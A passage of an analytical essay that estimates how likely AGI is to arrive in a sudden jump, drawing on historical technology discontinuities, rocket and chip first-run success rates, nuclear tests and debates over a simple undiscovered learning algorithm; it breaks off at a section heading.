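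Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The image recognition data covered only two years before the breakthrough being examined, so that result is weak evidence.

The 32% figure is the share of trends that jumped at some point in the period studied, which for some trends was thousands of years. To estimate how likely AGI is to arrive in a jump, we need the chance that a particular advance is part of a jump. AI Impacts gives several rates that are closer to this. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump. About 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, and they accounted for about 14% of total progress.

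The last two figures differ because a jump is larger than an ordinary improvement. Suppose a trend climbs from 0 to 100 in 70 steps, and one of the steps is a jump of 14 units. Jumps make up only 1.4% of the steps, but if we pick a level between 0 and 100 at random, there is a 14% chance that the trend passed it during the jump.

AGI is a level of ability, so the most relevant of these figures is 14%, which Grace describes as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large, clear jump. The true rate for ordinary trends is probably lower, given how the team chose its cases. However, the figure leaves out jumps of less than a century's progress, and in a field as fast as AI, a jump of five or ten years could be enough to skip the weaker versions.

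### A broader sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen technologies for having jumped. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the jumps big, so by his count 24% of the technologies had a big jump.

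Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 out of 50, or 8%. He also thinks the stricter test excludes some real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press, because the data are poor.

For AI, he raised the chance of a large, clear jump at some point to about 30%, and put the rate at about 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He based this on general forecasting experience and said more thought might change it substantially. Together, the two figures imply about a 5% chance of such a jump in a given decade.

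A member of the AI Impacts team objected that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, are broad enough to contain many separate technologies, so they could easily include a big jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere then sorted the categories by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of the broad ones and 24% of the narrow ones. That counts against the objection, although Sempere himself decided which categories were broad.

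Another critic accepted a 24% chance of a jump over the whole history of a field but thought the chance of one just as AI reaches human level was much lower, because a jump could come at any other time and because so many people now work on AI that they have probably already found most of the easy gains. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives some support for the second point. While shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, a title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic, speeds mostly rose in small steps. There were more jumps in the age of aircraft, when crossing records seem to have mattered less. AI Impacts calls this weak evidence.

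The same critic objected to what Sempere had measured. People began using far more petroleum after about 1850, but that doesn't mean their ability to heat homes or travel long distances jumped. The type of transistor that made modern chips possible was at first slower and less reliable than its predecessor. When it appeared, the number of computations a dollar could buy kept growing at about the same rate.

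Others object that anyone who looks hard enough can find a smooth curve behind any event, including the Industrial Revolution. They would rather ask whether a change surprised people. Surprise is a reasonable test of how much warning there was in practice, but it doesn't tell us whether weaker versions of a technology existed, because a few specialists may have watched those versions improve for years while everyone else ignored them.

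### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear weapons come closest to the kind of jump that people imagine for AGI. The usual measure of an explosive is its relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to do the work of one kilogram of the explosive. The best figure rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, and then nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 in 1945.

The rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings in a thousand years, or one every 500 years. At that rate, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken some 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. The result is still over 3,000 years if the earlier trend was linear.

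*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) gives two reasons for the size of the jump. First, nuclear reactions typically release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical reactions, and no fuels fall between the strongest chemical ones and the weakest nuclear ones. Second, a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, which is enough material for the neutrons from splitting atoms to keep splitting others. Engineers therefore could not start with a nuclear bomb barely better than TNT and improve it.

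The second reason matters because a powerful new principle doesn't always cause a jump. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to beat the piston-engined ones were only slightly faster. The land speed record then climbed more steeply.

A commenter on Grace's essay objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett had the force of only about ten tons of TNT, and a bomb made from impure plutonium would also give a relatively small explosion. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett's power per kilogram was still similar to that of other nuclear weapons. He added that the important question was whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945, which nobody in the discussion knew.

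A new learning algorithm could cause a similar jump if it was useless below a certain size and worked very well above it. Even then, people might see the jump coming. From about 1939, most physicists came to believe that nuclear weapons were plausible, so they had several years' notice from theory, although they could not have predicted them from existing explosives.

The jump is also much less clear if we measure explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 prices, an additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including its share of the whole programme's costs. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price excludes the other costs of a conventional bomb.

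AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. AI Impacts also argues that when a breakthrough promises a large gain, developers will spend nearly as much to reach it as the gain is worth, so the product is much better but also much more expensive. The first system to match people at every task could likewise be too expensive to count as AGI under Davidson's definition.

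### The transatlantic telegraph

The first nuclear device worked when its builders tested it, but a jump can also follow a series of failures. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. Cyrus West Field led five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic.

The first attempt to lay a transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1857, failed, and so did the first of two attempts in 1858. The second cable of 1858 carried messages, but its insulation deteriorated and it went dead within about six weeks. In 1865 the cable snapped after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles. The fifth attempt, in 1866, produced a cable that lasted.

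AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the first working cable, in 1858, as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, and the 1866 cable as a jump of 1,335 years. The 1858 cable was one of the largest jumps on record, but it took three attempts to lay and soon broke.

The *Great Eastern*, which laid the 1866 cable, is a similar case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. A boiler explosion killed six people on its maiden voyage, and the ship then lost money for years. AI Impacts still counts it as a jump of about 400 years of progress, because it measures the ship's size.

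AI Impacts' data include the best performance known at each date but not how many failures came before it, so we can't use them to estimate how often a new design works when first run. Even if we knew that AGI would arrive in a jump, these data would give us no reason to expect the first full-scale training run to succeed.

The telegraph also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic. The 1858 cable took more than 16 hours to send 98 words from Queen Victoria, and at that rate a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Weaker versions of the technology also existed already, since people had been using telegraphs on land for years, though none could cross an ocean.

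AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looks at a broader measure, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance. From 1840 to 2015, this measure never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In 2023, AI Impacts added a note that the analysis contains errors it hasn't yet corrected, but it thinks the conclusion probably holds.

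### Non-stop transatlantic flight

Steamships got faster for decades before anyone flew across the Atlantic. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, the crossing took more than 10 days in the late 1830s and about 6 days by the 1870s. In June 1919, the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. That was around four times the speed of the best liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

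Aircraft gradually gained both speed and range between 1903 and 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required some 1,600 miles. Aircraft could not affect the Atlantic record until they had enough range to cross, so the speed they had gained over 16 years appeared in the record all at once.

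Many weaker aircraft therefore came before this flight. One of them had crossed the Atlantic a few weeks earlier, but it flew in stages and took more than ten days, longer than a liner took. Atlantic crossing times thus fell suddenly, even though aircraft had been improving steadily.

AI could produce the same pattern. Suppose an office job requires ten skills, and an employer can't use an AI system for it until the system has all ten. While the system has nine and is slowly improving at the tenth, the number of these jobs it can do alone stays at zero. When it masters the tenth, it may already be much faster than a person at the other nine. The number would then jump, even though people had been able to watch and test the system for years.

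Grace thinks people could have predicted such a jump for intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must go extremely fast to travel far. To cross the Atlantic it needs to reach roughly 7,000 knots, far more than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and anyone following both trends could have worked out that the speed record for sending a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

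Progress also often sped up after a jump. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If AI follows this pattern, further rapid gains would probably follow a sudden first AGI.

### Measures that start from zero

AI Impacts excludes quantities that start from zero, such as the number of AGIs, because it needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend. The base rates above therefore cover an entirely new kind of thing only if it improved on something people were already measuring. For example, there was no earlier trend in the power of nuclear bombs, but there were a thousand years of data on explosives.

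AI Impacts leaves out cases in which a new technology starts high on some measure. For example, the first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, so the width of the widest aeroplane went from zero to 40 feet in one step. People who expect a jump could argue that AGI is one of these cases, because it might start at a high level of some ability that no earlier machine had at all.

AI Impacts replies that if the new ability matters, it will also affect something broader that people have measured before. If AGI suddenly gained a skill that transformed the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would jump too. AI Impacts knows of no technology that started high on an important measure without causing a jump in a broader one. It admits it may not have looked at broad enough measures, and it says a counterexample would make the argument it is replying to more convincing.

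For AGI, the broader measure would have to be something like general ability, which has no agreed scale. As *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out, recent AI progress looks close to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, but exponential when measured by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The essay argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different scales, and that neither really measures capability.

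Counting in years gets around part of this problem. If one scale is a stretched version of the other, a system that is five years ahead of the straight line on the first will also be five years ahead of the exponential curve on the second. The result still depends on which curve the researcher chooses. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were following the steeper curve that seems to fit the data better.

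Even with the right curve, nobody knows what score on either scale would amount to AGI. If that score is slightly above the best current system's, an ordinary improvement could produce the first AGI. If it is far above, the first AGI could follow a long series of ordinary improvements, or a new design could reach it in one large jump.

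## How often complex machines work the first time

To estimate how often a new design works on its first full run, we need records that include the failures. Regulators and engineers have kept such records for rockets and computer chips, and a country's first nuclear test is hard to hide. These machines are complex and expensive, and their builders had strong reasons to get them right the first time, though none of them is much like an AGI.

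### New rockets

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) gives the worldwide record for new rockets from 1980 to 2002. Builders that had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced builders failed in 5 of 18. The guide counts a builder as experienced if it had at least one earlier rocket with an estimated failure rate of a third or less.

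The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) covers the same period and also lists 29 maiden flights, but it counts 14 failures while the FAA's figures add up to 13, possibly because they define failure differently. The Space Review counts missions that left a satellite in a poor orbit as failures. The FAA considers whether the rocket completed every phase of flight and whether any fault could have brought a stage or debris down to Earth. The FAA's record also starts at liftoff, so it leaves out rockets that explode on the launch pad before then.

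According to The Space Review, 48% of maiden flights failed, compared with about 6% of all space launches since 1980. New rockets failed at twice the average rate or more for at least their first eight flights. The failure rate for new builders fell from 73% on first flights to 33% on third flights, partly because many builders did not survive a second failure. A recent case in Kulu's *Small Launchers 2025* (2025) is ABL, which raised over $500 million, lost its first rocket in 2023 and switched to making missiles the next year.

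New rockets have not become much more reliable since then. Seradata, which runs a launch database, counts 18 failures in 40 maiden flights since 2010 (45%) in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), though its table lists only 39 rockets. The failure rate falls to 7 in 26 for second flights and 1 in 18 for third flights. Of the 18 rockets that failed at first, 13 had flown again by March 2025, and 8 of those succeeded on their second flight.

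Seradata published these figures after the German company Isar Aerospace launched its first Spectrum rocket, which fell into the sea after about 30 seconds. Seradata counted the flight as a failure, although Isar's chief executive called it "a great success" because the engines had lit and the rocket had left the ground.

These samples are small enough to mislead. In 2013, Seradata's *Analysis and Data* noted that only 3 of the 10 brand-new rockets launched since 2000 had failed on their maiden flights, and suggested that new rockets were getting more reliable. But if the true failure rate had been 45% all along, there would still have been a 27% chance of three or fewer failures in ten flights.

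Once a rocket has flown twice, the FAA accepts an estimate from Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts from even odds, which suit new rockets because about half of them fail on their first flight, though the same odds were absurd for AI research in 1956.

Modified versions of existing rockets do much better. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, the NASA engineers Cross and Vesely (2018) looked at the first two flights of new American models from experienced builders between 1980 and 2017. They found 15 failures in 151 flights, or about 10%. They counted a rocket as new if it had a significant change, such as a new engine or different boosters, so their list includes more than two dozen versions of the Delta rocket.

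Rockets seem especially likely to fail when both the engine and the builder are new. Draft guidance in the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* includes an example with 67 early flights by new operators, sorted into three groups by whether the operator had ever built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. In one group, 10 of 14 flights failed, compared with 9 of 53 in the other two groups combined. The FAA doesn't say which operators are in the worst group, but they are probably the ones it elsewhere calls "brand new", which have no experience and use a new engine.

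Most new AI models resemble a new version of the Delta, because they change some parts of a design that already works. A new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would be more like a new rocket with a new engine.

### First nuclear tests

Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons. *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* lists the size of each country's first explosion in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. The figures are 19 for the United States, 25 each for the Soviet Union and Britain, 60 for France, 22 for China, 12 for India and about 9 for Pakistan. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, produced only 0.5 to 0.9 kilotons.

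North Korean officials told China two hours before their first nuclear test to expect about four kilotons, according to Arms Control Today's *New Details Emerge on NK Nuclear Program*, and afterwards they maintained that the test had succeeded. The physicists Garwin and von Hippel, in *A Technical Analysis*, judged that it had not gone as planned. American aircraft collected radioactive debris, which showed that the device had produced a nuclear explosion. First tests have therefore succeeded eight times out of eight if any nuclear explosion counts, and seven times out of eight if the explosion has to reach several kilotons.

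This record is far better than that of new rockets, but the eight tests were not independent. The Soviet device of 1949 closely followed an American design, and British scientists had worked on the American project during the war. Everyone after 1945 also knew that a bomb was possible. Pakistan said it set off five devices on the same day, so a dud among them could have gone unnoticed. Only the American test of July 1945 used a principle that nobody had used in a weapon before.

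The United States had built two kinds of bomb by then, and both worked the first time they were detonated. One fired a piece of uranium into another, like a shell down a gun barrel. The physicists were so sure of this design that the air force dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test. The other used precisely timed explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The physicists were less sure of that one, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert first.

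### Computer chips

A chip company sends a finished design to a factory, which makes a first batch. If the design can go into production unchanged, the company has achieved first-silicon success. If not, the company has to correct the design and pay for another build, called a respin.

First-silicon success, meaning that a chip's first manufactured version works, has become rare. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group survey people who work on custom chips. The share reporting first-silicon success fell from 33% in 2016 (Siemens, *Conclusion*, 2017) to 24% in 2022 (SemiWiki, *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*), 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in 2026 (Siemens EDA, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 2026).

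Figures from before 2024 are not directly comparable with later ones because the organisers began recruiting participants differently that year, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution with comparisons across the change. But the figure fell both between 2016 and 2022 and between 2024 and 2026, and the method stayed the same within each period.

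The 2026 figure comes from a sample of 320 people, and Siemens EDA notes that many of them work on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to design. Siemens also sells tools for finding faults before manufacture, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. At least some of the gap between chips and rockets exists because success is defined more strictly for chips. A chip can run almost all its software correctly and still need a respin because one fault makes it too unsafe or unreliable to sell.

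| Machines | What counts as working | Worked first time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rockets from new builders, 1980–2002 | Completes every phase of flight without a dangerous fault | 3 of 11 (27%) | FAA |
| New rockets from experienced builders, 1980–2002 | Same | 13 of 18 (72%) | FAA |
| New rockets from all builders, 2010 to March 2025 | Seradata rates the flight a success | 22 of 40 (55%) | Seradata |
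| New or modified American rockets from experienced builders, first two flights, 1980–2017 | Loses neither the rocket nor the mission | 136 of 151 (90%) | Cross and Vesely |
| First nuclear tests, by country | Explodes with a force of several kilotons or more | 7 of 8 (88%) | *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* |
| Custom chips, 2024 survey | Goes into production without a respin | 14% | Siemens EDA |
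| Custom chips, 2026 survey | Same | 5% | Siemens EDA |

The table leaves out machines that never reached a first full run. Kulu tracks 216 small launchers, many more than the 39 rockets of all sizes in Seradata's table, and rockets that never launch aren't counted as failures. Several countries also gave up their nuclear weapons programmes without testing anything. The rates therefore apply only to machines that somebody thought were ready to try.

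### Two first flights and the testing behind them

The Wright brothers flew gliders for three years before they tried a powered aeroplane. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the forces on up to 200 miniature wings. They used the results to design a new glider, flew it hundreds of times in 1902, and learned to balance and turn it. By 1903 they had working wings and controls, and mainly needed to add an engine and propellers.

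The Wright brothers' first attempt at powered flight failed. On 14 December 1903 Wilbur took off, climbed too steeply, stalled and came down after three and a half seconds, damaging the machine. The brothers repaired it, and three days later Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. The first attempt failed more because of the piloting than the design, but it would still count as a failure in a strict record of first full runs.

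Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted, steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896. He then built a much larger version to carry a pilot, without first learning to control a full-size glider. It fell into the Potomac River both times he launched it in late 1903.

The Saturn V, which later took astronauts to the Moon, is probably the best-known case of a complex machine working the first time. Engineers often tested a multi-stage rocket by flying the first stage with dummy stages on top and adding the working upper stages on later flights. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered that the Saturn V fly with all three stages live on its first flight. If the lower stages worked, engineers would also learn something about the upper ones, and NASA would need fewer flights. Wernher von Braun's team, which was developing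 the rocket, had doubts, but the first flight succeeded on 9 November 1967.

Engineers had spent years testing the Saturn V's parts before the complete rocket first flew, and many of those parts had failed. The third stage had already flown on a smaller rocket, the Saturn IB. Early versions of the main engine tended to burn unstably and destroy themselves, and engineers needed around 2,000 full-scale firings to fix the problem. They also lost two test versions of the second stage on the ground, in 1965 and 1966. Before assembling the rocket, they fired the flight stages on test stands.

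On the Saturn V's second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart in orbit. If these problems had occurred on the first flight, the Saturn V would count as a rocket that did not work the first time.

All four launches of the N1, the Soviet Union's Moon rocket, failed. Its first stage had 30 engines, and engineers never fired the whole stage on the ground.

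### Why the rates differ

A machine is more likely to work the first time if its builders can predict how the whole will behave from what they know about the parts. Physicists could do this for the uranium bomb in 1945. They had measured how neutrons behave in uranium, and the rest of the weapon was essentially a gun.

Rocket engineers also estimate a rocket's risk of failure from the risks of its parts, but Cross and Vesely found that this makes new rockets look much safer than they are. The usual models describe a mature rocket and leave out or understate design errors, assembly mistakes and poor quality control, which cause many early failures. A rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it is once mature.

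Cross and Vesely used the early flight record of each kind of part to estimate the risk of a rocket's first flight. They imagined a two-stage rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid boosters. No single part had more than about a 2% chance of failing, but when they combined all the parts with the product rule, the rocket had a 13% chance of failing on its first flight. If the boosters, the upper-stage engines and their steering had already flown on other rockets, the chance fell to 9%, and the remaining new parts caused most of the risk.

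Testing parts separately helps only with faults that lie inside a part. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished chip can fail under real conditions even when every block is correct and the software runs properly in a simulation of the hardware. For example, one team might assume that a block always has full power, while another team writes software that lowers the power to save energy, and each team's tests would pass. Chip companies spend about half of all project time looking for such faults, according to the 2026 survey, and still rarely succeed with the first build.

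Some machines also tolerate larger errors than others. A nuclear device that explodes with half the expected force is still a nuclear explosive, but a rocket that reaches only 95% of the speed it needs for orbit falls back to Earth. Chips may tolerate the least, since a single mistake among billions of transistors can force the manufacturer to revise the design and make the chip again.

Experience makes a large difference too. Between 1980 and 2002, new rocket builders failed on their maiden flights more than twice as often as experienced ones. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports a similar pattern among carmakers and cloud-computing firms that used to buy chips and now design their own, though it gives no separate figures for them. These firms hire good engineers, but they haven't yet learned which unusual cases tend to make a project fail.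 Many are used to releasing software quickly and fixing it later, which is hard to do with a chip when the masks for making it cost tens of millions of dollars.

Some builders don't try very hard to succeed the first time. The FAA notes in its draft guidance that companies with a "fail fast, fail forward" approach usually lose more of their early rockets than builders who try to find every weakness before launch. A company that can afford to lose three rockets may learn faster by launching early. A low success rate on first flights can therefore reflect the decision to launch early as well as the difficulty of building a rocket.

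### Which of these conditions AI development meets

No one has a theory that can predict from a description of a new learning algorithm whether it will produce general intelligence. Developers can often predict how well a large training run will do from smaller runs of the same design, but a new kind of algorithm would at first have no earlier runs to go by. Its inventors would have less basis for predicting success than physicists had in 1945, even for the plutonium bomb.

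AI developers are better placed to test their work. The computers are already proven, and engineers can check the data and much of the code before a large run. They can also run the complete algorithm on a small scale, which is harder with a rocket. But general intelligence would be a property of the whole trained system. A program might read its data correctly and learn exactly as its designers intended, but never learn to plan. A small version might also behave differently from a large one, as Langley's flying machines did.

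Errors in training are also easier to recover from than errors in a rocket launch. The program adjusts its own numbers to improve its performance, so it can often make up for some bad data or a badly chosen setting. If a run starts to go wrong, engineers can stop it, fix the cause and continue from a saved copy, whereas a rocket generally can't return to the pad when an engine fails. This makes success more likely, but it is unclear whether a run that engineers have stopped and repaired several times still counts as a first full run.

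Nobody has built an AGI, although some teams have trained many large AI models. If one of those teams tried a new algorithm, the closest comparison among rocket builders might be an experienced one using an unfamiliar engine. A small group of researchers with a new idea who had never done a large training run would be more like the builders that failed on 8 of 11 maiden flights.

The cost of a run may matter more than any of this. If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip could train a human-level system, a team would have little reason to spend months checking its design first. It might succeed on its fifth run within a week, which would give everyone outside the team only a few days' more warning than success on the first run.

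Most rocket and chip builders already know that machines of the same general kind can work, so they mainly need to avoid mistakes. But a new AGI design may fail because the idea behind it is wrong, however careful the engineers are. A 55% success rate for new rockets therefore doesn't mean the next proposed AGI design has a 55% chance of working.

The rates are more useful if we assume that a design will eventually produce AGI, and ask whether it will do so on its first full run or a later one. We should then leave out machines that never worked. By March 2025, 31 of the 39 rockets in Seradata's table had succeeded at least once, and 21 of those had done so on their maiden flight. That is 68%, compared with 54% of all 39. The rate for chips would probably change much less, because the survey counts how many builds a project needs before production, and most projects that make a first build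 presumably reach production.

We can't assume that either rate applies to AGI. Companies rarely publish their failed training runs, so we can't add AI models to the table and see whether their rate is closer to that of rockets or chips.

It would also be harder to tell whether an AGI had worked. Engineers can check whether a satellite is in the right orbit or a chip meets its written specification, but no comparable specification exists for AGI. After the first full run, a team might need months of testing to find out what the system could do, and it would probably fix weaknesses as it found them. By the time the system passed everyone's tests, it might be quite different from the one the first run produced.

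## Arguments for and against a single simple design

Rockets and chips often fail the first time because they have many parts, and a fault in one part can ruin the whole machine. Some researchers think general intelligence is different and rests on one fairly simple learning algorithm. If nobody has found that algorithm yet, finding it could cause a sudden jump in AI capability. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a scenario in which a single key insight turns AI from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence, and machines go from far below human level to human level or beyond with no gradual progress in between.

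A simple algorithm would not be enough by itself to cause a jump. If people already have the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly building bigger machines, and AI Impacts notes that this would traditionally lead people to expect gradual progress. If half-finished versions of the algorithm work half as well, weaker systems will come first. People who expect a jump therefore have to argue that the algorithm is simple, that nobody has found it yet, and that incomplete versions do almost nothing.

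Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known early case for a jump, including in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In his scenario, which Cannell (2023) summarizes critically in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a team discovers the key to intelligence and builds a human-level AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own code until it far surpasses human brains. He reasons partly that evolution gave humans a "core to generality" that earlier primates lacked, and that humans have only a minimal, early version of it. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) revived and extended Hanson's case for gradual progress, as Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

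### Apes, humans and brain size

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet only humans have farms, science and rockets. Human abilities grew quickly after very slow progress, and Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this an intuitively compelling reason to think AI abilities might do the same at some point.

AI Impacts replies that evolution favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, rather than selecting for the things humans are unusually good at. It is unclear that humans were such a large improvement on earlier hominids in short-term physical and social success. According to the summary in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano similarly argues that evolution keeps a change only if it helps in the present environment, so an ability can improve quickly in one period and stall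 or decline in another. AI developers, by contrast, select for the abilities they want. If breeders had spent a million years selecting chimpanzees for reasoning, they might have produced a long series of animals, each a little closer to human level.

One participant in the discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks such changes probably existed. For AI, the participant says, what matters is whether developers would overlook similar changes to their programs. Developers seem less likely to do so than evolution was, because they are looking for such changes, but they could still miss one that brings no benefit in small tests. After examining Christiano's reply critically, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

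It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual brains. Language lets people pass on inventions, so a modern engineer uses ideas that thousands of others worked out. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and if this explained more of human success than sharing inventions did.

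Brain size gives a related argument. Cannell estimates that a brain three times as large and a childhood three times as long gave humans roughly ten times as much learning as other primates, and he thinks this was enough for language to emerge. AI might also improve disproportionately with more hardware. But AI Impacts points out that developers would then already be using enormous amounts of hardware before they reached AGI. For a jump to happen, the opportunity would have to appear suddenly, for example because somebody found an algorithm that used hardware much more efficiently. The argument from brain size therefore depends on there being an undiscovered algorithm, which it can't show.

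None of this suggests that a new design would work on its first full run. Nervous systems had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years before humans appeared, and the human brain was a modified version of one that already worked. In this respect, it was more like a new model of the Delta rocket than a new builder's first rocket.

### The cortex and the genome

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies brain algorithms and AGI safety, uses the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as his main evidence that a better algorithm exists. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the whole cortex runs more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from a random state and learns everything from vision to running a company. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations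 that support some of them are toy models. Byrnes argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation with all the abilities of the cortex. Nobody has such a simulation, so he concludes that at least one powerful algorithm is still undiscovered.

One commenter on his essay doubts that we would recognise the algorithm if we already had it, because networks of biological neurons are so unlike artificial ones. The commenter also notes that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, but not much better, and takes this to mean that most gains come from scale. Someone else replies that the designs could all share the same weakness.

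A third commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspects that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On this view, LLMs lack what the deeper structures provide, and AGI will probably be an LLM with some extra parts. Today's LLMs would then be weaker versions of AGI, and there would be no jump from one to the other.

Byrnes also argues that the algorithm of the whole brain can't be very complicated, because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body too. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design.

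This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm is short, though one commenter suspects that other machinery in the body builds parts of the algorithm that the genes don't contain. It is much weaker evidence for a jump, because how a transformer learns could also be described in a few pages, and LLMs still went through many weaker versions.

AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps are still rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps. Suppose we start with a 14% chance that AGI arrives in a jump, based on the history of technology, and then learn that simple inventions cause jumps twice as often as average. Even if we were certain that intelligence is simple, the chance would rise only to 28%.

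Simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time, which may explain why nobody has found the algorithm despite its value. Byrnes compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. Many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He also says that causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what, confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. The comparison with proofs is limited, because programmers would still have to build, debug and train a learning algorithm after somebody thought of it, whereas a proof is finished once somebody writes it down correctly.

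They could also fail at that stage even with the right algorithm. One critic of Byrnes points out that a correct copy of the brain's algorithm might still learn nothing interesting in the wrong surroundings, and says he knows of no brilliant people who grew up as feral children. Byrnes had written that simulations of a correct theory *would* do everything the cortex does. He changed this to say that people *could* build such simulations from the theory, because a simulation can also fail because of a poor training environment, a bug or badly chosen settings.

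He doesn't expect a suitable environment to be hard to set up. He guesses that an existing virtual world where the young AGI can move around and stack blocks would probably be enough, along with free access to the internet, especially YouTube. But he acknowledges that the right algorithm could fail its first full run, or its first several, and that a team that didn't know it had the right algorithm might give up on it.

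### AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by one method, starting from random play against itself. AI Impacts had heard people claim that this was a jump in the ability to play several games with the same system, which would make jumps from similar technologies more likely. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim, but it questioned whether anyone had cared enough about that measure to work on it before. It also thought that one jump among many areas of AI progress would not raise the odds very much.

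Board games are easy to simulate and always end with a clear result, whereas a program learning to run a company may get no clear feedback on a decision for years. AlphaZero also followed earlier DeepMind programs that had beaten the best human players at Go.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from AlphaZero, which learned from scratch instead of by copying human games. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little more. He expects the same of a brain-like AGI.

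The comparison with AlphaZero is good evidence that a system that learns without copying people need not stop at human level. It is less useful as evidence that nothing weaker comes first, because AlphaZero passed through every level from beginner to champion during training, and anyone with access to the saved copies could have played against them. A team training an AGI this way would also have weaker versions to test, though perhaps only for a few days or weeks.

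### Why Byrnes expects little work after the first weak results

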